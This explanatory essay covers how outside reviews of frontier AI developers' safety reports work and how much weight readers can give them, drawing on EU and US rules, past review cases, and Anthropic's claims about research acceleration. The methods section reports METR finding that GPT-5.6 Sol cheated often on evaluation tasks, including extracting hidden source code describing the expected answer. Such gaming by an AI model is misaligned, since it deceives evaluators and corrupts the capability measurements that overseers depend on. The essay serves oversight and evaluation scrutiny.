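The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, but they can do this themselves. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also commit to using qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. The developer chooses the evaluator, reports to the EU's AI Office and publishes at most a summary. The office has been able to enforce the act's rules on these models since August 2026.

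The code also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it doesn't specify what that means. They propose a common way of describing levels of access so that companies and regulators at least mean the same thing when they discuss it. Under the current wording, Apollo's interviews with approved staff and METR's desks at Anthropic could both count as appropriate.

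The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker still. President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed it on 29 September. The companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding", and its single page does not explain how the reviews should work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI already counts its four assessments toward its commitments under the accord. Another signatory could hire a firm of its choice for a week, reserve the right to approve the report, and plausibly claim to have kept the same promise.

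## Checks on conflicts, methods and disclosure in a developer's safety report

The White House accord lets a developer call almost anything an independent evaluation, so readers have to decide for themselves how much weight to give a review. The seven cases so far suggest what to check.

| Case | Who commissioned it | Who chose and paid the reviewers | What the reviewers saw | Who could block publication | Was disagreement published? | What changed later |
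|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis committee | US nuclear regulators | The NRC did both | The whole study and the outside comments | Possibly the NRC, though Lewis reported no interference | Yes, in detail | The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary |
| BioInitiative Report | Its own authors | The authors chose them; payment unknown | The draft | Only the authors | No | The 2012 update proposed even stricter limits |
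| Glyphosate papers of 2000 and 2016 | Monsanto, apparently in 2000 and openly in 2016 | Journal editors chose the referees, who are usually unpaid | The manuscripts | The editors | No | One retraction and five corrections |
| International and California AI reports | The UK government and California's governor | Countries nominated some reviewers; payment unknown | Drafts | No outside government, company or reviewer | Very little in the first, a summary in the second | Parts of the California report became law |
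| Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR, which takes no fees | Unredacted reports, staff answers and some internal evidence | Anthropic, in 2026 | Yes | Anthropic corrected or rewrote several claims |
| DeepMind's safety case | The reviewers themselves | Nobody at DeepMind | The published text, plus one clarification | Nobody at DeepMind | Yes | DeepMind made no public reply |
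| Research speed at Anthropic | Anthropic, by invitation | Anthropic chose METR, which takes no fees | Confidential data and about 15 interviews | Nobody, but Anthropic could remove evidence | In part | Anthropic said it had crossed its own threshold |

Funding explains less of the variation in this table than one might expect. The NRC chose and paid the Lewis committee, which wrote one of the harshest of the seven reviews. The BioInitiative Report stressed its independence from industry but left out some studies that disagreed with it. The number of readers doesn't explain much either. The Reactor Safety Study drew about 90 letters before publication, and the glyphosate panel's overview paper had nine referees.

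Reviewers' access made more of a difference. The Lewis committee could redo the study's calculations and METR could question Anthropic's staff, and both found errors that other readers had missed. The referees of the glyphosate papers saw only the manuscripts, so they could not tell who had written them. It also helped when reviewers published their objections. The NRC could hardly keep endorsing a summary after its own committee had publicly criticized it in detail. Nobody knows whether the BioInitiative Report's dozen reviewers objected to anything.

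The seven cases in the table cannot prove a general rule. Each was chosen because something went wrong or because somebody wrote about it at length, so a bad review that stayed secret would be missing. Open reviews also make faults easier to see, so they may look more effective than they were. The table is better used to suggest questions than to score reviews.

### Conflicts of interest

The check for conflicts of interest comes first because it takes only minutes and shows a reader where to be careful. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, guidance on reporting randomized trials, points out that a conflict is a risk of bias, not a sign of wrongdoing.

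The main conflict in a developer's safety report is obvious, since the company sells the model it is assessing, and sponsored drug studies reach favorable conclusions more often than others do. The less obvious conflicts belong to the outside reviewers, and to any employees whose opinions the company uses as evidence. A reader can ask:

- Who paid for the review, and did the reviewer get anything else of value, such as free computing power?
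- Does any author, reviewer or survey respondent own shares in the developer or sell something that the report recommends?
- Have the reviewers worked for the developer, advised it, or written any of the research they are now judging?
- Who picked the reviewer, and what would the reviewer lose by being harsh?

A missing disclosure statement does not show whether authors have conflicts of interest. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined 31 reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. In 13 of them, the authors had conflicts that the article did not disclose. Statements were missing from 13 of the 22 reviews whose authors had ties to the food industry and from six of the nine whose authors had none.

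The same 31 reviews are a good reason to read a report's results before its conclusions. Of the 22 with industry ties, only four had results that favored the drinks, but 18 had favorable conclusions. One of the other nine had a favorable conclusion. The sample is small and comes from one area of nutrition research, but readers can check any report for a gap between its results and its conclusions.

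Reviewers' own ties are harder to find, even at journals. *Conflict of interest in the peer review process* looked at two samples of published referee reports, with 330 and 263 reviewers, and found no statement about conflicts from 28% of reviewers in the first and 30% in the second. None of the 31 editors whose names were public had made one.

Authors should also explain what they did about a conflict. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, the equivalent guidance for systematic reviews, gives the example of a team that might keep one of its members from judging a study which that member also wrote. The BioInitiative authors, by contrast, let Lennart Hardell assess his own group's work on brain tumors. An AI company could take the equivalent precaution by having someone other than the team that built a model decide whether it had passed a safety test.

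### Does disclosure sharpen reviewers?

Gekker and colleagues justified showing the authors' disclosure statement to RAND's reviewers by saying research demonstrates that such information "sharpens their scrutiny of methodology and conclusions", but they cited no study at that point in the text.

Lippert, Callaham and Lo wrote in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* (2011) that nobody had yet studied how reviewers understand and use disclosures when they judge an article. They invited 410 reviewers of an emergency medicine journal to take a survey, but what reviewers think about disclosures may differ from how they use them. A randomized trial by John and others, published in the *BMJ* in 2019, compared reviewers who saw the authors' disclosures with reviewers who did not, and found no detectable effect on their ratings of the manuscripts.

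RAND could still be right despite that result, because a reviewer might write sharper comments and still give the same score, and the trial may have missed a small effect. RAND also asked its reviewers pointed questions about possible bias in the paper, and it used only reviewers with no financial interest in organizations that the recommendations could affect. The questions seem more likely to help than disclosure alone, though the trial provides no evidence about them. Disclosure is still worth having because readers can use it, even if referees mostly don't.

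### Claims, samples and results that would have counted against them

The checks on methods take longer, and they matter most, because an author's conflicts of interest don't settle whether the report is right. STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports"), published in 2025, is a good guide to what a reader should expect. Its first version covers tests of chemical and biological abilities. Under the standard, developers should report what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decision.

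None of those requests is specific to biology, and the AEF-1 standard includes similar requests for outside evaluators. But a reporting standard only makes a test easier to judge, so a developer could follow STREAM perfectly while describing a poor test. STREAM also suits claims about tests better than claims about a whole company, such as how fast its research is progressing.

The exact wording of a claim deserves the most attention. In April 2026 Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Claude Mythos Preview made them, and the typical answer was about four times. In the same system card, the company estimated that the model had sped up its overall progress by less than a factor of two. Both figures could be right, but a reader who remembers only "four times faster" would confuse them, because the first is about a person's output and the second is about the pace of the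 company's research.

The choice of denominator can change a percentage. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The model cheated more often in these tests than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

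Suppose that a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed without cheating, 20 succeed by cheating and 30 fail. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if the evaluator excludes those attempts. A developer can honestly publish any of these rates if the report explains the choice.

A report should also give a margin of error for each score, and readers should compare that margin with the difference the developer wants them to notice. An example is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released on 1 September. On the AECI, the company's index of general capability, Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 and the earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 160.73, a gap of 1.25 points. Their 95% intervals, 158.20 to 169.00 and 157.35 to 167.11, mostly overlapped.

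Scores on the index also change when Anthropic adds new models, because it refits the whole index each time. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, gave Opus 5's score as 162.1 in July. By September, refitting had lowered it by 1.37 points, though the model had not changed. Anthropic disclosed this and correctly noted that such shifts are well within the error bars, but this one was larger than the gap between the two models.

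The last question about methods is whether the developer says what result would have counted against its claim. Anthropic has an internal test called CoBench, which gives a model the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%. This is a useful commitment because a model that scored 90% would remove one of the company's reasons for saying that the model cannot replace those staff. If a developer names no such result, readers cannot tell whether any evidence would have changed its conclusion.

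Barrett and colleagues argued that DeepMind's safety case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which would make a product more useful, so the company will be working to add them. Unless the case names the behavior that would invalidate it, a developer can keep citing it after its own engineers have added abilities that make it obsolete.

### What the reviewer reviewed

Once readers know what the developer claims and on what evidence, they can ask how much of it an outsider has checked. That depends on which version the reviewer saw, which parts the reviewer skipped, what the developer removed, and whether the reviewer could disagree publicly.

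The version tested matters because developers keep changing their models. According to the September card, Anthropic has outsiders test different versions of a model, with and without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A finding about one version may not hold for another. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each audit to list the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings to lapse automatically when one of those conditions fails.

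METR's May review of Anthropic's section on automated research set a good example by making clear what METR had and had not seen. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the public evidence separately from the nonpublic evidence, which included Anthropic's internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. Readers can therefore see which of METR's judgments they could reproduce themselves.

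Redactions are easiest to accept when the reviewer explains what role the withheld information played. In its test of Mythos 5.1, METR told readers that it had used one source it could not disclose to become more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities. That is much better than not mentioning the source, though readers still cannot judge whether it justified the added confidence.

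Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, but no undue influence over the conclusions. They would also let auditors choose their own measures, since a reviewer who is free to publish anything can still have little to report if the company picked all the tests. A reader should look for the reviewer's first draft, or at least a list of changes made at the developer's request, to see whether the developer corrected facts or edited conclusions.

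### Three reviews, one published

All of these checks apply to published reviews, but a developer might commission several and publish only the one it likes. A simple calculation shows how much this would matter.

Suppose a reviewer favorably reviews 90% of sound models and 30% of unsound ones. A favorable review is then three times as likely if the model is sound. Someone who first thought the model equally likely to be sound or unsound should, after a favorable review, put the chance that it is sound at 75%.

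Now suppose that the developer commissions three independent reviews and shows only the best. The public sees a favorable review unless all three are unfavorable:

- For a sound model, the chance is 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%.
- For an unsound model, it is 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%.

The ratio falls to about 1.5 to 1, and the 75% to 60%. The published review is weaker evidence only because a similar one would probably have appeared even if the model were unsound. The review may still be excellent and its author honest.

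| What happens | What it should tell the reader |
|---|---|
| The developer commissions one review and it is favorable | 3 to 1 for a sound model |
| The developer commissions three and shows only the best, which is favorable | About 1.5 to 1 for a sound model |
| The developer commissions three and publishes all of them, and all are favorable | 27 to 1 for a sound model |
| The developer announces one review but suppresses it because it is unfavorable | 7 to 1 against a sound model |

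The bottom row applies only if readers can tell a suppressed review from a late one, and in practice they often can't. The 27 to 1 ratio is also too high for real reviewers, who tend to share methods and overlook the same errors. This overlap would also make it less useful for the developer to shop around for a reviewer, because three reviewers who always agreed would leave it nothing to choose between.

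A reader who sees one favorable review cannot tell which of the first two rows applies. The remedy is to announce each review before anyone knows the result, giving the reviewer's name, the subject and the expected completion date. It would then look suspicious if three reviews were announced but only one was published. METR had part of this protection in March 2026, when it could announce its review of Anthropic's report despite the company's veto.

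Announcements would not reveal every kind of selection, because a company could sound out reviewers informally and commission only the friendliest one. A developer could also be selective with its own tests, for example by running 20 and reporting only the best five.

### The research-acceleration claim for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, while METR was still studying research speed at the company. In the executive summary of the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its own measurements "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in how fast it develops models, and that external testing had produced "findings consistent with this determination".

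The claim matters because of the company's own safety policy. As Anthropic explained in the September card for Mythos 5.1, a model crosses the policy's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. The sentence about a 2× acceleration concerns the second condition.

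The outside testing was partly by METR. In its summary of the test, METR (2026) disclosed the main terms, which make several of the checks easy:

| Check | What a reader can verify | What a reader cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Anthropic was judging its own product, and METR worked unpaid | Whether the staff who made the judgment own shares |
| Choice of reviewer | Anthropic named METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design | Whether it approached anyone else |
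| Exact claim | The wording, and how it differs from earlier cards | How Anthropic separates AI's contribution from other causes |
| Sample | METR used five tasks and had access for 10 business days | Whether those tasks represent research at Anthropic |
| Uncertainty | The claim comes without an estimate or a range | How close to 2× the internal measures came |
| Contrary result | The line is at 2× | Which readings would have led Anthropic to say it had crossed it |
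| Version reviewed | METR tested the model before release, through an API (a connection for software) | Whether that model matched the released one in every respect |
| Parts not reviewed | METR did not set out to verify any threshold in Anthropic's policies, or to assess the model's alignment | Whether METR would place the model below the threshold |
| Redactions and dissent | METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the result | What Anthropic changed |

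Anthropic's wording of the claim has changed. In July, it wrote that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". At the start of September, it wrote in one part of the Mythos 5.1 card that the model's ability to speed up research was "in line with current trends", and in another that it did not observe a sustained 2× acceleration. For Opus 5.5, it summarized that its measures "do not show" such an acceleration. These statements are compatible, but the last is the most cautious because acceleration could occur without the measures detecting it.

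That possibility is worth taking seriously because Anthropic admitted in the card for Mythos 5.1 that its indicators lag, so it would have difficulty measuring very recent acceleration. It also wrote that many of the internal measures were too sensitive to publish. Requiring an acceleration to be "sustained" adds a further delay. If an acceleration had to last six months to count, and the indicators ran three months late, the company could truthfully repeat its claim for nine months after research had doubled in speed. Both periods are hypothetical, since the claim specifies neither.

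Numbers that are easier to check are becoming scarce. Anthropic did not run its older automated research tests on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had passed the highest human scores on many of them. thezvi had already complained in July that the tests of autonomy were "fully saturated" and that the company was "going on vibes", meaning impressions from everyday use. Those impressions are some evidence, since Anthropic's staff use the models all day, but METR's review of the survey of 16 employees showed how easily a company can read too much into them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measurement is becoming harder for outsiders too.

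The phrase about external testing sounds stronger than it is. METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It based its evaluation mainly on how well the model did at long, difficult tasks. That is reasonable evidence on the first question, but no test of a model can settle the second, which is about the company's recent history. Anthropic addresses the second question in its sentence about its internal measures.

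The test of Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier shows what the word "consistent" can leave out. METR suspected that the model's abilities were not enough for a drastic acceleration, which fits Anthropic's claim. But METR also found that the model did markedly better than two earlier Claude models in a contest to train a small language model quickly. It called this consistent with an above-trend gain in some of the skills needed for AI research, though it thought Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks. METR considered it outside its scope to check how Anthropic calculates the overall speed-up. In the executive summary, Anthropic wrote only that METR's findings were consistent with its assessment.

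Readers who wanted to know that had to turn to page 40 of the card. For Opus 5.5, they can start with METR's summary on its own website. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), opens by telling customers that METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release. That is accurate, but a customer could easily take it to mean that the two testers had approved the model.

Later evidence suggests that the claim was probably true as worded, but only narrowly. In November METR put the total speed-up at a factor of 1.9 and credited AI with about 80% of the increase. On those figures, AI alone sped up research by a factor of roughly 1.6 or 1.7, depending on how one separates its effect from the other causes, and by more than 2 at the top of METR's range. Anthropic later said that it had crossed the threshold. If it had published an estimate and a definition of "sustained"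 with the September claim, customers would have known that the company was already close to the threshold.
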